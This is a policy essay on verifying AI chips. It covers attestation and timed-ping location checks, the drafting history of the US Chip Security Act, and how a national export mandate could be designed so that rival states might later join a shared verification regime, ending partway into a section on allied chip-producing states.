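# From national chip security mandates to jointly governed verification of AI chips

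## What chip security mandates check, and what shared verification would need

A chip security mandate is a national rule that requires AI chips, usually exported ones, to carry or be covered by a mechanism that detects diversion or misuse. These chips, called AI accelerators, do the vast amounts of parallel arithmetic behind large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and a frontier developer may use more than 100,000 of them to train a single system. Since 2022 the United States has controlled exports of the most capable accelerators to China and some other countries. Smugglers have evaded the controls often enough that Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification, a way to check roughly where a chip is.

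A joint verification regime would use many of the same parts for a different purpose. Several states, including rivals, would write the rules together, share control of the cryptographic keys and see the results of checks that apply to all of them. A rival here means a state outside the mandating state's alliance whose participation a mutual regime needs, mainly China, or the United States from Beijing's point of view. No such regime exists. Interest in one comes from the prospect of an international agreement on AI, perhaps a cap on the size of training runs, which neither side would sign without a way to check that the other was complying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, and still concluded that states could probably verify many agreements of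 this kind without speculative advances, some with existing hardware alone and others only after major investment in new infrastructure.

The United States may soon build part of that infrastructure anyway, to catch smugglers. Whether a rival could ever rely on it depends on the details of how the checks work.

### One check, from challenge to signed reply

Digital signatures use a pair of numbers. The private number, called the signing key, produces a signature, and anyone can use the public number to confirm that the signature came from that key. Whoever holds a signing key therefore controls what a chip, or a person checking a chip, will accept as genuine.

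*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), for example, describes the root of trust on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys and that its other security claims depend on. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private identity key into fuses on each chip. It keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. Each time the chip starts, it checks its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip, which Nvidia can update) for Nvidia's signature and does not run firmware without it.

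Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity, firmware or state. On the H100 it goes like this:

1. The party that wants assurance generates a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip collects measurements of its firmware and configuration, adds the nonce and signs the bundle with an attestation key. The chip generates that key at each full reset, and the identity key in the fuses certifies it.
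3. The bundle goes to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the signature, confirms that the certificates lead back to Nvidia and looks for any that Nvidia has revoked. It also rejects a nonce it has already processed for that chip in the past day.
4. The service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia issues for that chip model and driver version.
5. If everything matches, the service returns a signed token, and the party that asked applies its own policy to decide whether to trust the chip.

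The nonce stops an owner from recording one valid reply and reusing it. A pass means that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware has just answered this challenge, but it doesn't show where the chip is.

Nvidia is also involved in nearly every step. It signs the firmware, certifies the chip's identity, issues the reference values and runs the service that compares them. Nertney mentions that sites without internet access can verify locally, at the risk of using out-of-date revocation lists, but the certificates and reference values still come from Nvidia. An American regulator can accept this, but a Chinese regulator would have to trust an American company, subject to American law, about every chip it asked about.

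### Turning delay into distance

A verifier can check a chip's location as well as its identity by timing the chip's response. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its response with its private key, and the server measures how long the response took.

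The arithmetic is short. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back, so the greatest possible distance is

distance ≤ 100 km × (round-trip time − processing time), with times in milliseconds.

A reply after 1 ms puts the chip within about 100 km of the server, even if the verifier subtracts nothing for processing. If the verifier knows that the chip needs at least 0.2 ms to compute its answer, the limit tightens to 80 km. Most errors are safe, because congestion and indirect cable routes delay replies, which can only enlarge the circle of possible locations. Subtracting more processing time than the chip really needs is unsafe, because it makes the circle too small.

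Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and there is a landmark server in the same city. Mainland China is about 2,000 km away at its nearest, so a signal through fibre takes at least 20 ms to get there and back. A reply in 8 ms is slow for a chip in the same city, but it places the chip within 800 km of the server, which rules out mainland China. A reply in 25 ms does not rule it out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when a measurement cannot exclude a forbidden location, regulators should treat the result as a failure and assume the chip is there.

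The signature matters as much as the response time. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer challenges for a chip in Shenzhen, but that computer cannot sign without the chip's key. It has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen, and the added delay shows that the chip is elsewhere. The trick works only if somebody extracts the private key and loads it onto the decoy, which is why O'Gara and colleagues say the method requires keys that a chip's owner cannot read.

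An owner can also make a chip seem closer than it is by using a faster connection than the verifier assumes. Many schemes convert delay to distance with ratios fitted to ordinary internet traffic, which is much slower than the fibre limit, so an owner can beat those ratios by renting a private fibre line or using a satellite link. Using the fibre limit instead prevents most of this, but it enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. Radio and laser signals through air or space travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so the limit that no link can beat is about 150 km of distance per millisecond of round-trip time.

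Larger circles hardly matter in Kuala Lumpur, but they matter a lot in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so the reply would have to come back in well under 1.5 ms to rule out China. With several landmark servers, a verifier can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues cite one protocol that still works when an adversary has compromised a certain percentage of the servers, which would help states that do not trust each other's servers.

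The timing method already runs on real hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration on H100s. Nvidia's own monitoring software also estimates location partly from signal delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, which cites Reuters. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

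The method leaves out more than it checks. An unpowered chip cannot reply, so its location is unknown while it sits in a crate or warehouse. A chip in the right place may also be working for the wrong customer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale. That claim looks less convincing now that Nvidia monitors a large fleet, but the article is still right that a chip's location does not show who controls it.

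The timing of a ping reveals nothing about what the chip computes. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, presents this as an advantage because nobody can use a ping to see a customer's models or data. It probably is an advantage for export enforcement, but verifying a treaty that limits training runs would require information about the computation. O'Gara and colleagues discuss ways for chips to report how much computation they have done, which other chips they are connected to and even some properties of the training data, without handing over the model itself. These methods are much less mature than a timed ping and still raise many open research questions.

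### Finding diverted chips

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that models trends in AI, gives a median estimate that smuggled chips account for roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. At the top of its range, they would have made up most of China's AI compute by the end of 2025. Indictments and journalists have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, and any estimate of smuggling beyond those is an inference about what investigators have missed. Smugglers have many opportunities to divert chips, because factories outside the United States make most of them, and the chips may then pass through a server manufacturer,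 a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user.

In October 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the most thorough comparison of ways to locate AI chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, reviews physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inference from network connections and timed pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability.

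The CSET team then compared the cost-effectiveness of pings and physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with varying assumptions. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This is strong evidence about relative cost, but much weaker evidence about how much smuggling the pings would stop. Feldgoise expects the method to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but he says that it has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

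CSET recommends combining pings with a small number of physical inspections. Pings alone are not enough because a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the landmark servers instead of faking a reply. The regulator then can't tell that chip from a broken one or a spare on a shelf without sending someone to look.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), which IAPS published in July 2026, lists checks that exporters or officials could introduce in about a year. These cover who has the chips and for what purpose, as well as where they are.

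| Check | What it can establish | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are at the approved site | Labour and cost, so best kept for high-risk exports |
| Video walkthrough | The same, from a distance | Staging and AI-generated footage |
| Signal timing | Rough location, close to real time | Shipping and warehousing, before anyone installs the chips |
| Know-your-customer screening | Who is buying, and who owns the buyer | No ongoing monitoring after the sale |
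| Comparing declared use with company records | Whether the stated purpose fits the customer's business | No view of the actual computation |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, could do some of this itself. But it is short of staff and modern technology, and Avellar doubts that even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would close the gap. She therefore looks mainly to exporting companies and to independent auditors, who would be accredited under a system that does not yet exist. This is sensible for a small agency, but it leaves more of the checking to the mandating state's own companies, which doesn't help if a rival state is eventually meant to believe the results.

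### Four questions about control

The same technology for pinging a chip can be part of a national tool or a shared one. Which one it is depends on who must comply, who writes the specification, who holds the keys and who sees the results.

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for its data-centre chips, is a good test case. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, a day before its chief executive was due to face Congress, that it would require the service for non-US "neoclouds", the companies that rent out accelerators. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a serious deployment but still well under half the number that smugglers moved into China, according to the estimate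 Tavenner cites.

Foreign companies must comply with chip security mandates, but American ones need not. The Chip Security Act has a similar scope. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) applies to chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. This makes sense if the aim is to find diverted chips abroad. A treaty would also have to cover chips in the United States and chips that China makes for itself, and it would have to address how owners use them. More accurate location pings would not widen the Act's scope to match.

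Nvidia also writes the specification, at least for now. Its customers can read the source code of the agent that collects the data. According to Nvidia, attestation works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the service also monitors older Hopper chips such as the H100. A vendor's product decision therefore determines which chips can prove their integrity through this service. States in a joint regime would want to decide together which chips must support attestation, and to set requirements that other chipmakers could meet.

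Control of the signing keys is the main obstacle to sharing a national tool. Suppose Washington gave Beijing a live feed of every Fleet Intelligence result for American data centres. Each chip signs its evidence with certificates that lead back to Nvidia, and Nvidia's service compares that evidence with Nvidia's reference values. If the US government could compel the company to sign firmware that under-reported what a chip was doing, and to issue matching reference values, the feed would still show passes and Beijing could not tell that they were false. The same problem would arise for Washington with a Chinese vendor's chips. Access to results is of little use to a party that cannot rule out forgery, so a joint regime would probably need something like a k-of-n signature, in which any k of n key holders must act together to authorise a change. It would also need hardware that both sides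 can examine, which is the aim of proposals such as flexHEG, an open-source security processor in a tamper-protected enclosure.

Fleet Intelligence runs its integrity checks daily or on demand and shows the results to the customer, who can use the tool to verify chips for BIS audits. No foreign government receives the results. Sharing them with one would be technically easy, and it is the most tempting concession to offer first because the key holder gives up so little. For the reason just given, a rival might not value it much.

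### Export enforcement as a trial

Avellar argues that future agreements on AI will need credible monitoring, and that export enforcement offers a chance to test the mechanisms in a narrow setting where they are immediately useful. Engineers do seem to need deployment to learn much of what they don't yet know. O'Gara and colleagues ask how accurate timing can be in and around the countries under export controls, how often it would raise false alarms, and whether it would scale to millions of chips. A few years of enforcement against people with money at stake would do much to answer these questions.

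Treaty verification would face a different opponent, though. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale of adversaries that ranges from those who spend little and fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who spend heavily and do not care who notices. Most smugglers are presumably near the lower end. A government cheating on a treaty would be in the middle or higher, and it would have physical possession of the chips and an intelligence service to work on them. A mechanism that works well against smugglers could therefore fail against such a government, and no one could predict that failure from the enforcement record.

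A technical success also wouldn't show that a rival will accept the tool. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's complaint that American AI experts had "revealed" that the company's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Whether the H20 had these functions hardly mattered. An American company had made the chip and Americans were publicly discussing how to track chips, which was enough for the regulator to question Nvidia. If anything, the regulator would have a better reason to object to a tracking system that had been proven to catch Chinese buyers.

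## Drafting a national mandate that others could later join

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act wrote it to catch smugglers, but it is still a good text for working out how a national mandate could allow for a later treaty. A statute settles which chips must be checked, who keeps the results and how much the Commerce Department can change without going back to Congress. Officials can reverse many of those choices later, but some are built into hardware that nobody can change.

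### Where the Act stands

As of December 9, 2026, no version of the Act was law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the nearly identical House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a rewritten version in March 2026. Supporters have since tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

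Supporters tried to add chip security rules to the defence bill in both chambers. In the House, Huizenga offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, which would add a chip security section. This was only a proposal. The House approved its bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, the Act was due to go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes put forward by the bill's leaders, as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported on July 15. The same package included the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in chip sales to countries such as China, and the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

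The Senate moved slowly after that. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee text. On November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) described the three chip measures as slated for "possible inclusion". Tim Scott chairs the Senate committee that has had Cotton's bill since 2025. On December 3 he signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico.

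House Republicans then published a new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) highlights two limits on sales. One caps shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume that vendors ship for use in the United States. The other requires the Commerce Department to refuse licences for sales of the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The report does not mention location checks or other chip security mechanisms, but it is short and could easily have left them out, so the omission is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the Act.

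### How the core duty changed

| Version | What exporters' chips would need | Deadline | Main qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bills | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days | Techniques feasible at enactment |
| March 2026 committee text | A mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | One year | The same, and only "to the maximum extent practicable" |
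| June 2026 amendment | The same as in March | One year | Techniques feasible at enactment, and only as far as the Commerce Secretary's own recommendations go |

The March text turned location verification from a requirement into an option. Commerce could accept a timed ping, on-site audits or some other mechanism. The June amendment keeps these options and adds a preliminary study. The Secretary would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective and that protect American technology leadership, then 60 more days to propose rules. The mandate could therefore end up requiring little, depending on what the Secretary recommends. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but notes that they are maximums and Commerce could move much faster.

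The versions also differ on what would come after location checks. The May 2025 House bill gives Commerce a year to study further mechanisms and then makes it require any that it judges appropriate. The study must cover "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The June amendment no longer requires the study to cover either, allows two years for the first study, and makes any new requirement optional.

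Deleting the study of workload verification is a loss for a joint regime, because early American work on it would have helped with any later limit on training runs. The other deletion is probably a gain, since research into altering chips after their sale would have given Beijing a good reason to distrust the whole programme.

Another deletion in the June amendment is less conspicuous but may matter more. The 2025 bills let Commerce look for mechanisms that served any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate, which would easily include an AI agreement with China. The amendment replaces that language with a list of narrower purposes, such as detecting diversion, protecting technology leadership and responding to industry feedback. A Secretary who wanted to prepare for mutual verification would have to justify the work as export enforcement.

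### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

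Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has described these conversations publicly. But his account fits what Nvidia has since done with Fleet Intelligence. The company already estimates location from signal delays, so it probably considered a timed ping feasible.

The SIA may have been considering a different question, since it represents many companies and some may lack Nvidia's firmware, staff or monitoring service. Questions about scale and false alarms also remain open. These uncertainties justify testing and a phased start, but they don't support the claim that the law requires something impossible, especially since the version that the House committee passed that same month let Commerce accept audits instead.

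The dispute matters legally because all three versions limit the first rule to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. If the public record contains only the trade group's doubts, Commerce will find it easier to settle for audits. Congress could easily fix this by requiring chip designers to answer technical questions in writing during the 210-day study, with trade secrets in a confidential annex.

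### A named technique or a performance standard

A law can name the technique that companies must use, or it can set a level of performance and let them choose how to reach it. Naming a technique gives regulators something definite to test and makes it harder for a company to substitute a weaker check, but it may tie everyone to a method that attackers later defeat or that only the leading vendor can supply. The 2025 bills took this approach in part, requiring location verification without specifying how to do it.

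A performance standard is better for a mandate that other states might join. A Chinese chipmaker could meet the same standard with its own design, and the two governments could argue about test results without first agreeing on whose product to use. But a performance standard can be too vague. The June amendment calls for "reliable verification" and, for methods outside its list, "significant confidence", but gives no numbers for either. So the Secretary could accept both an annual audit and a daily ping, even though they provide very different evidence.

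A useful standard would have to specify at least how quickly and reliably a check must detect that a chip has moved, how often it may raise a false alarm, and what kind of attacker it must withstand. The false-alarm rate is easy to neglect, but if regulators check 100,000 chips once a day and 0.1% of the checks on correctly placed chips raise an alarm, they would get about 100 false alarms a day, far too many for a short-staffed agency to investigate in person. Engineers should supply most of these numbers, but Congress could still require Commerce to publish them. Whether engineers should finish a specification before Congress legislates is a separate debate.

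Audits need a standard too. The amendment refers to "periodic" on-site audits or inventories. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before auditors arrive, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. That seems right, and it matters even more when inspecting a government, which can hide equipment on a scale few smugglers could manage.

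The amendment would also let the Secretary vary the mechanisms by region and by party. This makes sense for enforcement, because a ping needs much tighter timing in Hanoi than in Kuala Lumpur, and a company with a poor record deserves more inspections. Variation would also allow a pilot in which an outside body ran the landmark servers in one country. The amendment requires a "trusted" landmark server but doesn't define "trusted", so the Secretary could probably accept one that several states operate together.

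The same discretion could make a joint regime harder to build. If American companies abroad only had to file statements while everyone else had to answer pings, a rival would see the difference as a political ranking, and the results would be hard to compare. A uniform rule avoids both problems, but it subjects everyone to the checks that the riskiest locations need. A reasonable compromise is to fix the level of assurance for all parties and vary only the methods and frequency of checks needed to reach it.

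### Export-only or universal coverage

The amendment keeps the March text's export-only scope and adds that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. The limit suits a law against smuggling. Commerce already has authority over exports, and the largest American AI companies would oppose a domestic mandate. Allied governments object to a rule that binds only foreigners, but they may accept it to get the chips.

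A rival could not accept the exemption for domestic sales in a mutual agreement, and the exemption also weakens enforcement. Because the requirement applies only to exports, a vendor could sell chips without any security mechanism to an American buyer, who might then smuggle them out.

Universal coverage would solve both problems, but it would mean monitoring many law-abiding companies for the sake of an agreement that doesn't exist. Vendors could instead put the same capability in every chip and leave it off in the United States until a reciprocal agreement took effect. For a check that runs in software or firmware, this should add little cost, since a vendor would probably rather maintain one version than two. American customers might dislike a dormant tracking function, and the Chinese government might doubt that the US government would ever turn it on. But vendors wouldn't have to add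 the function later to a large number of chips already in use.

The amendment's definitions narrow the coverage further, to data-centre accelerators, and exclude central processors and network switches whose main job is to route traffic. Excluding switches spares the industry a lot of paperwork, and switches are of little use to a smuggler without accelerators. But training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data, so verifying a treaty might well require information about the network that connects them. The amendment also exempts companies that only manufacture chips for others. A treaty inspector would probably want production counts from their factories, because otherwise a state could keep undeclared chips out of every later check.

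The definition of diversion is another difficulty. The mechanisms must show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds. China could hardly join a system whose goal is to keep chips out of China. A neutral duty to verify that a chip is at its declared site with its declared user would catch the same smugglers and could apply to any country.

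The surrounding provisions reinforce the same message. The amendment includes an annual report on how the rocket force of China's military uses AI and exploits American and allied chip technology. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to put all three chip bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It is unclear from this how much of the objection concerned tracking rather than the limits on sales. Congress could order the military report in other legislation and pass the tracking rules separately, which would at least let Beijing respond to them on their own. But the Act would then lose its best chance of passing, which is the defence bill.

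### Who vouches for the chips and who keeps the data

The amendment would accept periodic "attestations" from companies that every chip is accounted for, which are different from the cryptographic statements that chips sign. A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, could make them if the Secretary is satisfied that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The option seems designed for American cloud companies with data centres abroad. It would save them money, and they have a lot to lose from lying to Commerce.

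It would look to a rival like an exemption for American companies. It would also leave some of the largest overseas data centres without technical checks, so engineers would learn less about how those checks perform. The amendment also lists any entity that the Secretary considers reliable as a possible source of attestations, and this could one day include an international inspectorate. But the condition that follows concerns control by the American company or its subsidiaries, so it is unclear how a wholly foreign entity would satisfy it. One sentence setting the same test of control for everyone would remove the doubt.

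The Secretary could also keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current end user. Under the 2025 bills, only licence holders had to supply this information. The June amendment extends the duty to almost anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or export, so Commerce could trace a chip through several intermediaries even if one of them refused to cooperate. Keeping the record in government also makes it easier to compare with licence applications and puts an official who answers to Congress in charge of it.

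But the record would also show where much of the world's AI infrastructure is. A foreign customer might reasonably worry about how other parts of the American government would use it, or who might steal it. The amendment does not provide for any foreign government or international body to see the record or help run it.

An independent custodian could hold the detailed data and report only failed checks to Commerce, releasing more for specific investigations. Other governments could later join the custodian's board or appoint their own auditors. The disadvantages are delay, cost and a second organisation that could be hacked or mismanaged. The custodian also would not reassure a rival much if American law could compel it to hand over everything. If the only goal is to stop smuggling, government custody is probably simpler and better. The case for a third party depends on how much one values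 the chance of sharing the system later.

Commerce might be able to experiment without a new law. The amendment requires the Secretary to explain how the rules would work in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and to offer flexibility where those laws call for a new approach. Commerce could use this flexibility to let a local custodian in, say, Malaysia or Germany hold the raw data and report only the results.

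The final rule may also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under the 2025 bills, licence holders had to report only credible information that something was wrong. The newer requirement is much stronger, because a smuggler who unplugs a chip produces no such information. It would also suit a joint regime, because states seldom hand over proof of their own violations but can agree in advance that an unexplained missing confirmation leads to an inspection.

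### Kill switches and geofencing

The amendment provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to take certain actions. These include requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops it working outside a permitted area. They also include requiring a mechanism that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity.

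This wording is weaker than a ban. Congress has not ordered the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the wording does not clearly stop a later Secretary from requiring one under another law or under the amendment's own allowance for "various other mechanisms". This matters because the Chinese regulator that questioned Nvidia in 2025 was worried about this function, and its lawyers can see that the clause does not clearly rule it out.

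Those who favour the softer wording would say that Washington should keep the ability to disable stolen chips. A future treaty might also rely on chips that enforce agreed limits automatically. The argument for a real prohibition is that a rival has no reason to accept an American security mechanism that Americans could later turn into a weapon. A drafter could accommodate both by forbidding remote disabling unless the country where the chip operates has agreed to it in a treaty. This would allow joint enforcement but rule out unilateral enforcement. A rival would still have to check that the hardware complied with the law.

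### A fixed design or scheduled revision

Vendors only have to build a fixed design once, and inspectors from a suspicious state can study it for years without worrying that an update has changed it. A fixed design also avoids revisions, each of which could introduce a new weakness or a hidden function. But attackers who have years to work on a mechanism that never changes will eventually defeat it.

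The amendment provides for revision, but only for a limited period. If it had become law in December 2026, the first rule would be due by December 2027, and the Secretary would have to review the mechanisms by each December from 2028 to 2031. New requirements could follow up to two years after a review, so the last could come in late 2033. Continuing the reviews indefinitely would suit a joint regime better, since AI chips and the reasons for checking them will probably have changed by then.

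The reviews must estimate what it would cost to tamper with the mechanisms or get around them at scale. That estimate would help other governments decide how much to rely on a check, provided Commerce published it instead of putting it in the classified annex that the amendment allows. A treaty would also need an estimate of what tampering would cost a state that can take chips apart in its own laboratories.

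Both the first report and the later reviews may recommend looser export rules for chips that include the mechanisms. This preserves some bargaining power, since buyers could get easier access to chips in return for accepting checks. But the Secretary could ignore the recommendations. A stronger version would specify in advance how far the rules would loosen for each test result. That would give vendors and buyers a reason to invest, but it would also commit the US government to sales it might regret after a crisis.

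The waiver raises a related problem. The Secretary could waive any requirement after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that there is a large enough supply of foreign chips outside the mandate that existing export powers have not dealt with. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. There is a reasonable case for the waiver even on verification grounds, because a strict mandate would leave fewer chips that anyone could check if buyers abandoned American chips for unmonitored ones.

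However, a rival that relied on the system could lose it in a month, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. A waiver that expired after a year and applied only to the affected products would be less disruptive. The condition about foreign chips also shows why a mutual regime might eventually suit American companies. If Chinese chips had to meet the same requirements, much of the reason for the waiver would go away.

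### What a later rule can undo

Whether a drafting choice can be reversed depends on who would have to act to change the result and whether the change would reach chips that customers already own.

| Choice | Who could change it | Effect on chips already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted mechanisms, regional differences, reporting times | Commerce, by issuing a new rule | Immediate for audits and reports; otherwise depends on firmware |
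| Domestic exemption, end of the reviews | Congress | The same |
| Ping software and the list of landmark servers | The vendor, through a signed update | Works if the chip supports the update and its owner installs it |
| The built-in keys that certify identity and check firmware | Nobody, once the chip has left the factory | None until the owner retires the chip |
| Location data that someone has already copied | Nobody | None |

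By this test, the domestic exemption is technically reversible, though reversing it would be politically difficult. Congress could repeal it, and if American chips had the same firmware as exported ones, checks could start soon afterwards. Commerce could likewise replace company attestations with outside audits at any time. These provisions matter and get most of the political attention, but they would not by themselves prevent a joint regime.

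The keys are different, because a chip such as the H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed in 2030 that new firmware should need both their signatures. Nvidia could sign an update that imposed this rule, but the chip would still accept a later update, signed by Nvidia alone, that removed it. Beijing would have to rely on Nvidia not to do this, and no change in American law could alter the chips already installed.

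The June amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. In the short term, this makes the mandate easier to reverse, because Commerce can start with software, learn from its mistakes, and avoid ordering vendors to build a permanent American key into every chip. But companies will keep selling chips whose root of trust belongs to one vendor. Since new chips take years to develop, a late decision to change this would leave a large stock of chips that a rival could not fully trust.

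The clause covers only location verification, and the amendment's definition of a chip security mechanism still includes hardware, so a Secretary could use the later reviews to consider replaceable keys or tamper protection. Requiring a particular design now would be a mistake, because nobody has shown which one a rival would accept. It is safer to require vendors to disclose which keys are permanent and who controls them, and to fund designs that let several parties share that control. Replaceable keys are also risky, because anyone who could authorise a replacement could take over the chip.

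Disclosing data is also irreversible. The Commerce Department could transfer its record to an independent custodian in 2030, but it could not prove that no other agency had kept a copy. A drafter who is unsure about shared custody should therefore collect less at the start, because asking for more data later is easy.

### Model clauses

The author wrote these clauses as illustrations, and none comes from a bill. They assume a mandate that begins with American exports and may or may not become part of a larger international arrangement.

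1. **Duty.** "A covered chip shall have a mechanism that verifies whether it is at its declared site and in the possession of its declared user." The wording names no enemy, so other states could adopt it unchanged.

2. **Standard.** "The Secretary shall publish the required detection time, detection rate, false-alarm rate and level of attack resistance, and shall accept any mechanism that passes a public test against them." Commerce could still demand more frequent checks where the risk was higher.

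3. **Coverage.** "The duty applies to exported chips. It shall apply to chips in the United States when Congress approves an agreement that imposes equivalent checks on the other parties." This keeps the exemption for now and gives a rival a specific way to end it.

4. **Verifiers.** "The Secretary shall accredit auditors and landmark-server operators under the same published criteria, wherever they have their headquarters. Audits shall include unannounced visits." American cloud companies could still file their own statements, but an outside auditor would test a sample.

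5. **Data.** "An independent custodian shall hold location and end-user records. It shall report failed checks to the Bureau of Industry and Security and release other records only for a documented investigation or under an agreement that Congress has approved." Enforcement would be somewhat slower, and the custodian would need a secure source of funding.

6. **Remote disabling.** "No mechanism under this Act may allow anyone to disable or degrade a chip remotely, unless the state where the chip operates has consented by treaty." This is a prohibition, where the June amendment has only a rule of construction.

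7. **Keys.** "Designers shall disclose to the Secretary, and publish as far as security permits, which keys in a covered chip are permanent and who controls them. The Secretary shall not require a permanent key that a single government controls." The clause leaves the design open while making it clear which chips a later agreement could include.

8. **Review and waiver.** "The Secretary shall review the standard every two years and publish an estimate of the cost of defeating it. A waiver shall name the products it covers and expire after one year." Unlike the June amendment, this sets no final review, so the standard could keep changing after other states had joined.

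## Aligning requirements among allied chip-producing states

Washington could require a location check on every exported Nvidia chip without asking any other government, because American export rules already apply to those chips worldwide. But a customer who dislikes the check could buy from a designer in a country that doesn't require one, and a foreign factory could make unrecorded chips. American inspectors also can't enter a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf unless the local government lets them. The United States needs partners to close these gaps, and a rival will find some kinds of partnership much easier to join than others.

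### What each state controls

A few governments have unusual power over the chip supply chain. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the chain's total value. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricated 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could make the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print them.

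| State | Main role | What its own law could probably require |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design and design software | Licence conditions on exports and on many foreign-made products |
| Taiwan | Fabrication | Export licences, customer checks and production records |
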